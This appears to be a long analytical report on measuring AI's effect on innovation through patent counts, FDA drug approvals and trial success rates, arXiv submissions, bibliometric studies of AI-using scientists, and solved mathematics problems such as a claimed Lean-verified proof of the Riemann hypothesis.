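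This filter removes most generative AI filings. Only about 9 percent of those made in 2025 were in two or more jurisdictions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026), partly because Chinese applicants file mostly at home and many portfolios are too new for their owners to have filed abroad yet. Because of that delay, the count for a given year would keep growing for a year or two after it first appeared, and analysts would have to compare each year with earlier years at the same age. The count could also rise because companies had started selling in more countries.

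Even a real rise in the number of inventions might not mean faster progress. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model companies that choose between small, safe improvements and ambitious combinations of distant ideas. AI makes the ambitious ones easier, but it also helps competitors, so each invention earns money for a shorter time before something replaces it. Once AI does enough of the research, companies in the model turn to smaller improvements. Inventions then arrive more often but each adds less, so knowledge as a whole may grow faster or slower. For example, if 100 inventions that each add one unit are replaced by 150 that each add 0.6, the count rises by half while progress falls by a tenth.

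Flat patent counts could be equally misleading, because companies can keep inventions secret. Axios counts 27 US patent applications by OpenAI, against 682 AI-related ones by Samsung in 2025. If the organisations that gain most from AI prefer secrecy, patent counts could miss much of a speedup.

The 18-month delay before patent applications are published matters more than it used to, because AI systems now improve so much in that time. Most of the newest applications available in December 2026 were filed around June 2025, so they describe inventions made with tools from early 2025 or before.

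## Drug development: approvals and the stages before them

Drug companies patent molecules years before they know whether the molecules help patients, and most never become medicines. Approvals are a stricter measure of innovation than patents, because a company has to convince a regulator that each drug works and is acceptably safe. But approvals come very late, because most of the drugs that American regulators approved in 2026 began as research projects at least a decade earlier, long before ChatGPT.

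### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that seems to drive a disease. Chemists search for a compound that acts on the target and adjust it until they have a preclinical candidate, a version good enough for formal safety tests in animals. The company then asks the regulator for permission to give the candidate to people. In the United States this request is called an investigational new drug application.

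Phase I trials test whether people tolerate the drug and how their bodies process it, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase II trials look for signs that it works in patients. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If the results are good, the company applies for approval.

Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, including a median of 8.3 years in clinical development, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods for designing molecules. About 7.9 percent of drugs that enter phase I win approval. The trade group BIO reported the same figure for 2011 to 2020, along with a success rate for each stage. The table shows those rates alongside average trial costs from the economics publication ProMarket.

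| Stage | Share that move on, percent | Average cost of a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52 | $4 million |
| Phase II | 29 | $13 million |
| Phase III | 58 | $20 million, often far more |
| Regulator's review | 91 | Not given |

Phase II eliminates the most drugs because it is the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. Cancer drugs are even less likely to succeed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that fewer than 5 percent of them get through all three phases, which take 10.8 years on average.

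### Two meanings of "approval rate"

People use "approval rate" to mean both the number of drugs that regulators approve in a year and the share of candidates that succeed. The two can move in opposite directions. At a success rate of 7.9 percent, about 630 drugs need to enter phase I each year to produce 50 approvals. If AI let companies start twice as many trials with candidates half as likely to succeed, they would still get 50 approvals, but the success rate would fall to about 4 percent. If AI instead helped them discard weak candidates before phase I, the success rate would rise while the number of approvals stayed the same.

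Annual approvals are the better measure of how many useful drugs appear. The success rate is closer to a measure of research productivity, although it leaves out everything companies spend before the first trial.

### Annual approvals and their noise

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a running list of novel drugs, meaning drugs never before marketed in the United States. The counts for the past decade are below.

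| Year | Novel drugs |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 22 |
| 2017 | 46 |
| 2018 | 59 |
| 2019 | 48 |
| 2020 | 53 |
| 2021 | 50 |
| 2022 | 37 |
| 2023 | 55 |
| 2024 | 50 |
| 2025 | 46 |
| 2026, to November 24 | At least 49 |

IntuitionLabs' *FDA Novel Drug Approvals 2026* (2026) gives the same totals for 2021 to 2025. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* lists 46 drugs approved through October 9. The agency approved asundexian, which prevents strokes, on November 9, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 9, 2026* (2026). Two cancer drugs, giredestrant and bezuclastinib, followed on November 23 and 24, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 23, 2026* (2026).

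The yearly number of approvals would vary by chance even if the underlying rate never changed. When events happen independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average. For an average of 50 approvals a year, the standard deviation is about 7.1, so the total would fall below 43 or above 57 in roughly a third of years. A 20 percent speedup would add 10 drugs a year, which would take about three years of data to detect under the detection rule (6.2 × (7.1/10)² ≈ 3.1).

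That is probably optimistic. From 2021 to 2025 the totals had a standard deviation of 6.7, about what chance alone would produce. Over the ten years from 2016 it was 10.5, largely because of the low count in 2016. With that larger deviation, a 20 percent rise would take about seven years to detect.

Quarterly figures are even easier to misread. The FDA approved 10 novel drugs in the first quarter of 2026, 13 in the second and 22 in the third, so the annualised pace rose from 40 to 88 within six months. If approvals average 12.5 a quarter, only about one quarter in a hundred will have 22 or more by chance. But over five years, there is about a one in six chance that at least one quarter will be that high.

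These waits start only after AI has affected approvals. If researchers found a target with AI in 2023 and the project took the usual 10 to 15 years, approval would come between 2033 and 2038. Detecting the effect with confidence would take three more years of data, so it would happen between 2036 and 2041 at the earliest.

Approval counts also give every drug equal weight. The 2026 list includes orforglipron, an obesity pill that millions of people might take, and an eye-disease version of bevacizumab, which the FDA first approved for cancer more than twenty years earlier. It also includes bulevirtide, a hepatitis drug that European regulators authorised in 2020, so its American approval date is a poor guide to when it was discovered.

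The number of approvals also depends on what counts as a new drug. *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes that total as a slight decrease from recent years. Prime Therapeutics' *Quarterly Drug Pipeline* (2026) adds 12 biological products to reach 58, above its ten-year average of 56.

### Eroom's law

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Jack Scannell and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. Eroom is Moore spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Like research in general, drug research became less productive even as its tools improved greatly, making it far cheaper to sequence genes and screen compounds.

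Scannell and colleagues suggested several causes. A new drug has to improve on all the good drugs that already exist, many of them now cheap. Regulators have raised their safety standards after each scandal. Companies tended to respond to problems by spending more, and many had switched to screening huge numbers of compounds against a single target, which may predict success in patients less well than older methods did. A faster way to design molecules would do little about the first two causes.

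The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 paper by Scannell, Michael Ringel and others, found that the number of drugs per dollar had begun to rise slightly. A rough calculation supports this. The FDA approved 21 novel drugs in 2010 and an average of 48 a year in 2021–25. If Eroom's law had continued, a dollar in 2025 would have bought less than a third as many drugs as in 2010. Companies would have had to increase their real spending about sevenfold to get 48 approvals a year, and the actual increase was far smaller.

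Generative AI can't explain a change that began around 2010. Ringel and colleagues point to better evidence for choosing targets, especially from human genetics, and to a shift towards rare diseases. Eglovitch reports that more than half of the novel drugs of 2025 were for rare diseases. Trials for these diseases usually need fewer patients, so the same budget can produce more approvals even if scientists are no better at finding drugs. An analyst who compared the 2020s with the trend before 2010 would credit AI with an improvement that had other causes.

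The number of drugs approved per dollar spent is also hard to measure for a single year. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives estimates of the cost of one approved drug that range from about $879 million to $2.6 billion. Most of the money behind this year's approvals was spent in earlier years, so a surge in AI investment would lower the ratio at first, as it would for research productivity in the whole economy.

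### Signals from earlier in the pipeline

Counting drugs as they enter trials would avoid most of the delay and much of the noise. If 630 drugs a year enter phase I, chance alone gives the annual count a standard deviation of about 25. A 20 percent rise would add about 126 drugs, or five standard deviations, so an analyst could detect it within a few months.

However, well-funded companies can inflate this count by putting weaker candidates into trials. Regulators allow a first trial if they judge the risk to volunteers acceptable, without having to judge whether the drug is likely to work. Counts of preclinical candidates, one step earlier, are even weaker evidence that drugs will work. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, says it has nominated 31 preclinical candidates and received clearance to test 13 of them in people.

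Insilico also reports that it takes 12 to 18 months on average to reach a preclinical candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years in traditional drug discovery, and that it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project. This is the most direct evidence that AI speeds up part of drug development, but the company chose both its own figure and the comparison. The result depends on when the company starts counting, since it can study a target for months before formally opening a project. An average over successful projects also leaves out those that never produced a candidate. A fairer comparison would match projects with and without AI on how well scientists already understood the target, and count failures in both groups.

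Success rates by phase become available later than counts of new trials but are harder to inflate. Their weakness is that detecting a change in them can take many trials. If 40 percent of drugs normally pass phase II and AI raises the rate to 50 percent, the detection rule requires about 150 completed phase II programmes. If AI raises the rate to 60 percent, about 37 are enough.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

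The best-known data cover far fewer drugs than that. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015.

| | Succeeded | Rate | 95 percent range | Historical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88 percent | 68 to 97 percent | 40 to 65 percent |
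| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40 percent | 12 to 74 percent | About 40 percent |

The counts appear in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of kidney disease research. The ranges show the true success rates that are compatible with the results, if the drugs were a random sample. The phase I result is better than chance would easily explain. The phase II result is compatible with AI having made drugs much worse or much better.

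The apparent effect of AI also depends on which historical average is used. Jayatunga and colleagues compare their phase II result, four successes out of ten drugs, with an average of about 40 percent, so AI seems to have made no difference. Compared with BIO's average of 29 percent, the same result would look like an improvement. Ten drugs are too few to support either conclusion.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for difficult cancer targets, offers a plausible explanation for the gap between Phase I and Phase II. Phase I mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how long it stays in the body, and AI may be good at designing molecules with the right properties. Phase II tests whether the target matters in the disease, which depends on biology that perhaps no one understands yet.

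*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a less flattering explanation from Andreas Bender and colleagues, which is that most AI projects involve well-established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If so, AI-developed drugs should be compared with other drugs for established targets, and their advantage in phase I could shrink or disappear.

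The consultancy BCG estimates that the phase I advantage would roughly double a drug's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent, according to ProMarket. BIO's rates give a similar result, with the overall chance rising from 7.9 to about 13 percent if the phase I success rate rises from 52 to 88 percent. Both calculations assume that the additional drugs that pass phase I do as well in later stages as the rest.

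Even if AI-discovered drugs were twice as likely to be approved, national totals would barely change yet. IntuitionLabs reports from the same analysis that only 67 of the 6,147 drugs in clinical development, about 1 percent, were AI-discovered. At ordinary success rates, they would produce about one American approval every two years. Doubling their odds would raise that to about one a year, a difference too small to detect in a count that varies by 7.

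No larger tally seems to have replaced this one, and reviews from 2026 still rely on its figures, which run only to 2023. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the investment research firm PitchBook also found a phase I success rate of 80 to 90 percent and expects AI to nearly double success rates. That forecast goes well beyond the evidence from phase II. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a critical review, concludes that AI-discovered compounds progress through trials at about the same rate as others.

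There have also been prominent failures. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of clinical setbacks, describes how Recursion reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994 and Exscientia ended a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested it would not work well enough. Most drugs fail, so a few failures or successes would not show whether AI helps.

### What counts as AI-discovered

Jayatunga and colleagues included old drugs for which AI had found a new use, and drugs that people designed for targets AI had found. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that many of the reported outcomes come from the companies themselves, and that companies apply the AI label inconsistently. One company may use AI at every step, while another uses it once to pick a starting compound.

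Success is almost as hard to define. DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug, had a favourable safety profile in phase I, but its developers dropped it. An analyst could count it as a success because it was safe or as a failure because it went no further.

The definition also determines whether an AI-discovered drug has already reached the market.

| Role of AI or computation | Example | American approval |
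|---|---|---|
| AI suggested a new use for an existing drug | Baricitinib for COVID-19 | May 2022 |
| Physical simulation helped design the molecule | Lirafugratinib for bile duct cancer | September 2026 |
| AI found the target and designed the molecule | Rentosertib for lung fibrosis | None yet |

Relay Therapeutics developed lirafugratinib using long simulations of how its target protein moves. Such simulations apply the laws of physics instead of learning patterns from data, so many people would not call them AI. It is similarly unclear whether zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, counts as AI-developed, because its developers relied heavily on physics-based software. Gardner (2026) reports in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that zasocitinib beat an approved rival in a phase III trial. The FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's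 *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

The computational scientist Peter Coveney has said that no AI drug has reached the market. Scientific Computing World also quotes him as saying it is debatable whether AI discovered some of the drugs credited to it. A count of AI-discovered drugs is useful only if someone defines the term before seeing which drugs succeed.

### Rentosertib

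Rentosertib is the most advanced clear case of AI-driven drug development. Insilico used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The company's software ranked a protein called TNIK as a promising target, and a generative chemistry system then proposed molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target to preclinical candidate took about 18 months, and describes a phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers.

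The phase IIa trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can exhale after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on the placebo.

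That result justified a larger trial but doesn't show that the drug works. Each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. The phase III trial, which Insilico announced in July 2026, will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks.

*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company hopes to enrol the last patient in November 2028, have initial results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030. Recruiting the patients will take about twice as long as treating each one. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI speeds up the work before a drug candidate exists, but after that "you’re moving with the speed of traffic."

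Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so even on this schedule the whole process would take almost 11 years, within the usual range of 10 to 15. If AI shortened the first stage from 2.5–4 years to 18 months, it saved 1 to 2.5 years, or roughly a tenth to a fifth of the time the project would otherwise have taken.

### What else moves the figures

A change in how quickly the FDA works can look like a change in innovation. Suppose the agency normally approved 50 drugs a year and permanently shortened every review by six months. It would approve eighteen months' worth of drugs that year, or 75, and then return to 50. The FDA has begun to speed up some reviews through a national priority voucher, which it gives to companies whose work fits government priorities. The first drug won approval under that scheme in 2025, and Prime Therapeutics expected several more.

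Staff shortages, by contrast, slow approvals. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). The net effect of vouchers and vacancies on the 2026 total is unclear, but either could easily move a few approvals from one calendar year into another.

Money affects both the number of trials and their apparent success. Among industry trials that stopped early for a stated reason, the share attributed to a sponsor's decision or a business reason has risen from three in ten to six in ten, according to The Priority Review's *Aumseqa, Baxfendy, and Boehringer Ingelheim* (2026). A promising drug can therefore count as a failure because its owner ran short of money. AI companies have had easier access to money than most. IntuitionLabs reports that Eli Lilly agreed in March 2026 to pay Insilico up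 to $2.75 billion, and that investors valued Chai Discovery, a two-year-old start-up, at $3.8 billion in July. Companies with such backing can continue trials that a poorer rival would have to stop, which would raise the success rate of AI-discovered drugs even if the molecules were no better.

The other large change is the growth of Chinese companies, which developed few original drugs a decade ago and now account for a substantial share of new candidates worldwide. Reforms since 2015 helped. Since 2018, for example, a company in China has been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. Drugs from Chinese laboratories have also begun to appear among American approvals, including the lymphoma drug sonrotoclax and the anaesthetic cipepofol in 2026.

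A worldwide count of new trials would therefore have risen without AI, and AI-discovered drugs are part of the same growth. Insilico is listed in Hong Kong and ran rentosertib's phase IIa trial at 22 Chinese sites. Some of its speed could come from quick, inexpensive laboratory work in China. Comparing its development times with those of Chinese companies that design drugs without AI would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of working in China.

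## Scientific papers: more output and the question of progress

Scientists can post a paper online as soon as they finish it, so papers can reflect a change in research years before patents or drug approvals do. The quickest count comes from arXiv, the largest preprint server, where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields post papers before peer review. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier (Boboris 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). But that June, Brand (2026) examined about twenty years of arXiv records in *Where is the acceleration of science?* and found little acceleration outside AI research.

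### Why the two findings differ

Much of the conflict comes from the dates the data cover. Boboris reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, or growth of about 10 percent a year. Over the next two years, growth averaged about 40 percent a year. If growth was steady over those two years, nearly three fifths of the increase came after September 2025, and Brand's data stop at the end of 2025. Chance can't explain the rise, because it would move a monthly count of 20,000 by only about 140.

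Much of the growth also came from one field. Brand found that the number of papers in cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, had more than quadrupled in recent years, while growth in other large categories had sped up slightly or not at all. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to cs.AI grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026. If cs.AI started with 10 percent of all submissions, a sixfold rise would account for about half of arXiv's growth, and the other categories combined would have grown by about 50 percent in two years, compared with 20 percent at the old pace. If it started with 15 percent, the others would have grown by only about 25 percent. Estimates of how far the acceleration spread beyond AI research therefore depend largely on cs.AI's starting share.

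The results also depend on how papers are counted. Brand found that papers per active author grew smoothly, with no jump after the release of ChatGPT. Among authors who had posted before 2020, output rose markedly when Brand counted every paper with an author's name on it, but was fairly flat when Brand divided each paper's credit among its authors. Most of the apparent gain came from larger teams. If four researchers who each wrote one paper a year alone start putting all four names on every paper, each goes from one paper a year to four, but the group still produces four.

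Boboris, by contrast, says submissions per author have risen sharply. Both accounts could be right if a few people account for much of the increase, because they would barely change the average across all authors. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small proportion of authors for a large number of low-quality papers.

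### The cap on submissions

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap and says that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault quotes arXiv's complaints about thin papers, dense AI-written ones and "salami" papers, in which researchers split one study into several articles. Such papers inflate paper counts as a measure of research progress, though Boboris also says that AI tools make parts of research faster and easier.

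Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose only about 1 percent. One month of data is too little to show whether the cap slowed growth.

The cap will make future counts harder to interpret. If submissions level off, researchers may be producing no more than before, or they may be saving papers for the next month or posting them elsewhere. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit, because it applies only to the submitter. In late 2025, arXiv had already stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an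 endorsement from an existing one. Both changes should have reduced submissions, so the underlying growth was probably somewhat faster than the totals suggest.

### What the papers contain

AI could also help researchers put more into each paper. Brand checked the full text of about 70,000 papers and found no increase in figures or tables. The average number of theorems and other formal results was flat, both per paper and per 10,000 words. The share of papers that linked to computer code rose, but no faster after ChatGPT's release than before. More theorems would not necessarily have meant more content, since a language model can help an author break one large result into several small ones.

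Brand's check on proofs is more informative. AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed 4,800 proofs, and a newer model reviewed some of them again. If authors were using AI to check their proofs before posting them, the errors that AI can find should have become rarer. The test only requires the reviewer to be equally reliable on old and new papers, so it can work even if the reviewer makes some mistakes. The error rate did not fall and may have risen in 2025, partly because of algebra slips and other mistakes that look easy to catch. Brand suspects that many authors were not using AI to check their work.

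These papers date from 2025 or earlier and predate the AI systems that solved well-known open problems in mathematics in 2026. The proof results are good evidence that AI had not yet changed ordinary practice in theoretical fields, but they are little help in judging what has happened since.

### Scientists who adopt AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) is the largest study of scientists who adopt AI. The final version covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including biology, physics and geology. The researchers trained a language model to identify which papers used AI based on their titles and abstracts, and it found 310,957, or 0.75 percent. Most of these papers used older techniques such as image-recognition networks, and the study's analysis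 of generative AI is preliminary.

Scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Young scientists who adopted AI took 7.3 years on average to lead a research project, compared with 8.7 years for young scientists who didn't. Larger teams probably don't explain the difference in output, since AI papers had 1.3 fewer authors on average.

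But adopters may have been more productive to begin with, as with companies that adopt AI. A well-funded laboratory can afford both a machine-learning specialist and more experiments. A study that identifies adopters from their papers is also more likely to pick out people who publish a lot. Suppose that 90 percent of scientists write 2 papers each, the other 10 percent write 20, and a random 0.75 percent of all papers use AI. A scientist with 2 papers has a 1.5 percent chance of having written an AI paper, and one with 20 papers has a 14 percent chance. The adopters would average about 11 papers and everyone else fewer than 4, a threefold gap, even though AI had not helped anyone write faster.

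Hao and colleagues tested for such differences. The gap remained among scientists who had published continuously for years and among scientists whose early careers were similar. They conclude that AI itself contributes to the advantage. That seems likely, but careers that begin alike can diverge for many reasons. A large grant, for example, may lead a scientist both to start using AI and to publish more. The threefold figure is probably much larger than the effect of AI alone.

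Evidence on language models is more recent. According to Castellacci and colleagues, Kusumegi and others analysed 2.1 million preprints in a 2025 *Science* paper and found that the output of researchers who adopted language models rose by 23.7 to 89.3 percent, depending on field and background. The gains were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among non-native English speakers, which suggests that much of the benefit came from help with writing.

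Even comparing researchers with their own earlier output can be misleading, because it is hard to tell when they started using a language model. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.5 percent of medical manuscripts disclose the use of one, so it usually has to be inferred from the text. Someone who starts using a chatbot in a year when they publish nothing is counted as an adopter only when their next paper comes out. Measured adoption therefore tends to coincide with productive periods, which exaggerates the gain in output.

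Individual gains of this size are roughly compatible with arXiv's growth. At the old growth rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026, but it received 63 percent more. These gains alone would explain the difference only if nearly every author had started using a language model within those two years. More capable tools, new authors and the small group of heavy submitters probably contributed too.

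The number of papers doesn't measure their quality. Complex prose used to accompany better work, but Kusumegi and colleagues found that it accompanied weaker work in papers written with language models, so editors and readers have lost a quick way to judge a manuscript. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one fabricated reference per 277 papers in early 2026, up from one per 2,828 in 2023. A fabricated reference shows that nobody checked the text carefully, though the paper's results may still be right.

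### Novel papers on similar topics

Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. They used a language model to place each paper in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63 percent less widely in this space than batches of other papers. The most likely reason they found is that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful. They also found that scientists engaged with one another 22 percent less in follow-up work on AI papers.

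The 4.63 percent figure compares AI papers with other papers, though people often quote it as if science as a whole had narrowed by that much. AI papers made up less than 1 percent of the total. If they were all additional to what scientists would otherwise have written, science as a whole would not have narrowed. The narrowing would become important if AI papers began to replace other work on a large scale.

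Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, reach a more favourable result using different measures. They compared peer-reviewed papers from 2004 to 2024, about 700,000 that used or developed AI and 430,000 that did not. They counted a paper as having an unusual combination of sources if it ranked in the top tenth of its field for citing journals that scientists rarely cite together. They counted it as introducing a new idea if its title or abstract contained a phrase that was new to science and that at least one later paper reused. The table shows how much more likely AI papers were to meet each standard, in percentage points, after adjusting for field, year, number of authors and similar factors.

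| Type of AI paper | Unusual combination of sources | New phrase that others reused | Top tenth for citations after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.1 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Applied an existing AI model | 19.1 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| Adapted a model to the field | 12.0 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| Developed new AI methods | 10.3 | 7.3 | 8.4 |

The largest effect is also the least convincing. As Ding and colleagues acknowledge, a biologist who uses image-recognition software on cells will naturally cite both computer science and biology journals. That combination is unusual even if the finding is routine. The result for new phrases avoids this problem but depends on the adjustments. Before adjustment, 20.6 percent of AI papers introduced a new phrase, compared with 22.4 percent of other papers.

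The two studies are compatible. If a hundred teams used the same software on a hundred types of cell, each paper would combine sources that scientists rarely cite together, but the papers would all look very much alike. Neither study can detect AI used only for writing or brainstorming, which is probably how most scientists use chatbots.

### The disruption index

Another way to judge whether papers matter is to see what later scientists stop citing. When a discovery replaces earlier work, people cite the discovery and ignore what came before it. When a paper refines earlier work, they cite both. The disruption index is built on this difference. For a given paper, an analyst collects all later papers that cite either that paper or anything in its reference list, then calculates

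disruption = (N₁ − N₂) ÷ (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

where N₁ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, N₂ the number that cite both, and N₃ the number that cite only its references. The index runs from −1 to 1. The table gives two imaginary papers, each with ten later papers to count.

| Later papers citing | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the paper itself (N₁) | 6 | 2 |
| The paper and its references (N₂) | 2 | 6 |
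| Only its references (N₃) | 2 | 2 |
| Disruption | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Michael Park and colleagues reported in 2023 that the average disruptiveness of papers and patents had been falling for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *Could AI slow science?* that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total grew exponentially, so their share kept shrinking.

Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that the decline was largely an artefact of missing data. If a database contains no references for a paper, then N₂ and N₃ are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 once it is cited. Such gaps are more common for old papers. Suppose that 20 percent of papers from 1950 have no recorded references, compared with 2 percent from 2010, and that all others average 0.05 in both years. Average disruption would fall from 0.24 to 0.07 without any change in science.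 Park and colleagues responded that the decline persists after they account for these papers.

Changes in citation habits are harder to rule out. Scientists now write longer reference lists, so they are more likely to cite both a paper and its predecessors. AI could push the index down further in the same way. If a writing assistant led two of the six authors who cited only Paper A to add one of Paper A's references, Paper A's score would fall from 0.4 to 0. The index also misses some obvious advances. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it doesn't classify the AlphaFold paper as disruptive, even though the AI system, which predicts protein shapes, led to a Nobel Prize in 2024.

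The index is also slow. With a five-year citation window, papers from 2026 would not have scores until 2031.

### Whether more papers mean more progress

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a July 2025 essay that AI might widen an existing gap between production and progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but they see no sign that major discoveries became correspondingly more frequent or important. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades, those of the 1980s seemed about as important as those of the 1910s. New phrases in paper titles stopped becoming more common in the early 2000s. About 90 percent of the discoveries that won Nobel prizes in 1970 were less than twenty years old, but by 2015 the share had dropped to 50 percent.

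Some of this evidence could have other explanations. Nobel committees can honour only a few discoveries a year, so the wait for a prize would also grow longer if important discoveries were becoming more common. All of the evidence supports the claim that progress per paper has fallen more strongly than the claim that overall progress has slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the overall trend is less clear.

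Narayanan and Kapoor also explain how producing more papers could slow science down. Researchers can read only so many papers. When too many new ones appear, they fall back on work that is already famous, and unfamiliar ideas are less likely to be noticed. Universities reward people for publishing often, which favours safe projects. AI makes papers easier to write, so it could strengthen both tendencies. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

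AI can also introduce errors. Narayanan and Kapoor report that misuse of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields even before generative AI. Accurate predictions from AI can also lead scientists to keep a wrong theory for longer, much as astronomers once predicted the planets' movements well using a model with the Earth at the centre.

One reader of the essay objected that it describes the language models of July 2025, whereas people who predict a great acceleration have far more capable systems in mind. The objection is serious because the argument about attention depends on people having to do all the reading. A system that could reliably find the few important papers among thousands of weak ones, or catch errors before publication, would relieve the bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They agree that AI could help this way and mention projects that already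 use it to look for errors. Brand's results on proofs suggest that such checking was not yet routine in 2025.

Some of the additional papers may also represent real progress. Avasthi argues that a scientist using AI tools and laboratory automation can move from one question to the next in days rather than months, while still choosing the questions and judging the results. On this view, arXiv's cap makes the pace at which science enters the record depend on how much time its volunteer moderators have. Avasthi offers no data to support the argument, and one would expect submissions to grow whether AI had sped up research or only made papers easier to write.

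*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* takes a middle position, predicting that the gains in science will come late, as they did with business computing. Like the J-curve for productivity, this prediction is hard to test early.

Tracking what happens to the extra papers would help settle the dispute. If they contain real discoveries, other scientists should reproduce their results and build on them about as often as they did with earlier papers. Finding out will take years in most fields, but it can take much less time where people can check a result directly, such as a proof that solves a problem mathematicians had already agreed was important.

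## Counting solved problems in mathematics and computing

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. By the next afternoon, volunteers had confirmed by computer that it was correct.

Few other kinds of discovery can be checked as quickly and definitively as a solution to an open problem in mathematics or computing. The problem was written down before anyone knew the answer, so nobody can adjust it to fit the result, and anyone can look up how old it is. Each problem counts only once, even if authors split the solution into several papers. Mathematicians also usually report what AI did, which makes attribution easier. It is harder to turn a series of solved problems into a rate.

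### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can confirm that each step follows from the steps before. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks on Alpöge's 17 million lines of code.

The first check needs human judgement, because a computer can't tell whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Alpöge proved a statement that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people then compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then went through the whole argument, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

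Ordinary written proofs are harder to settle. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft of Alessandro Masullo's attempt at such a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

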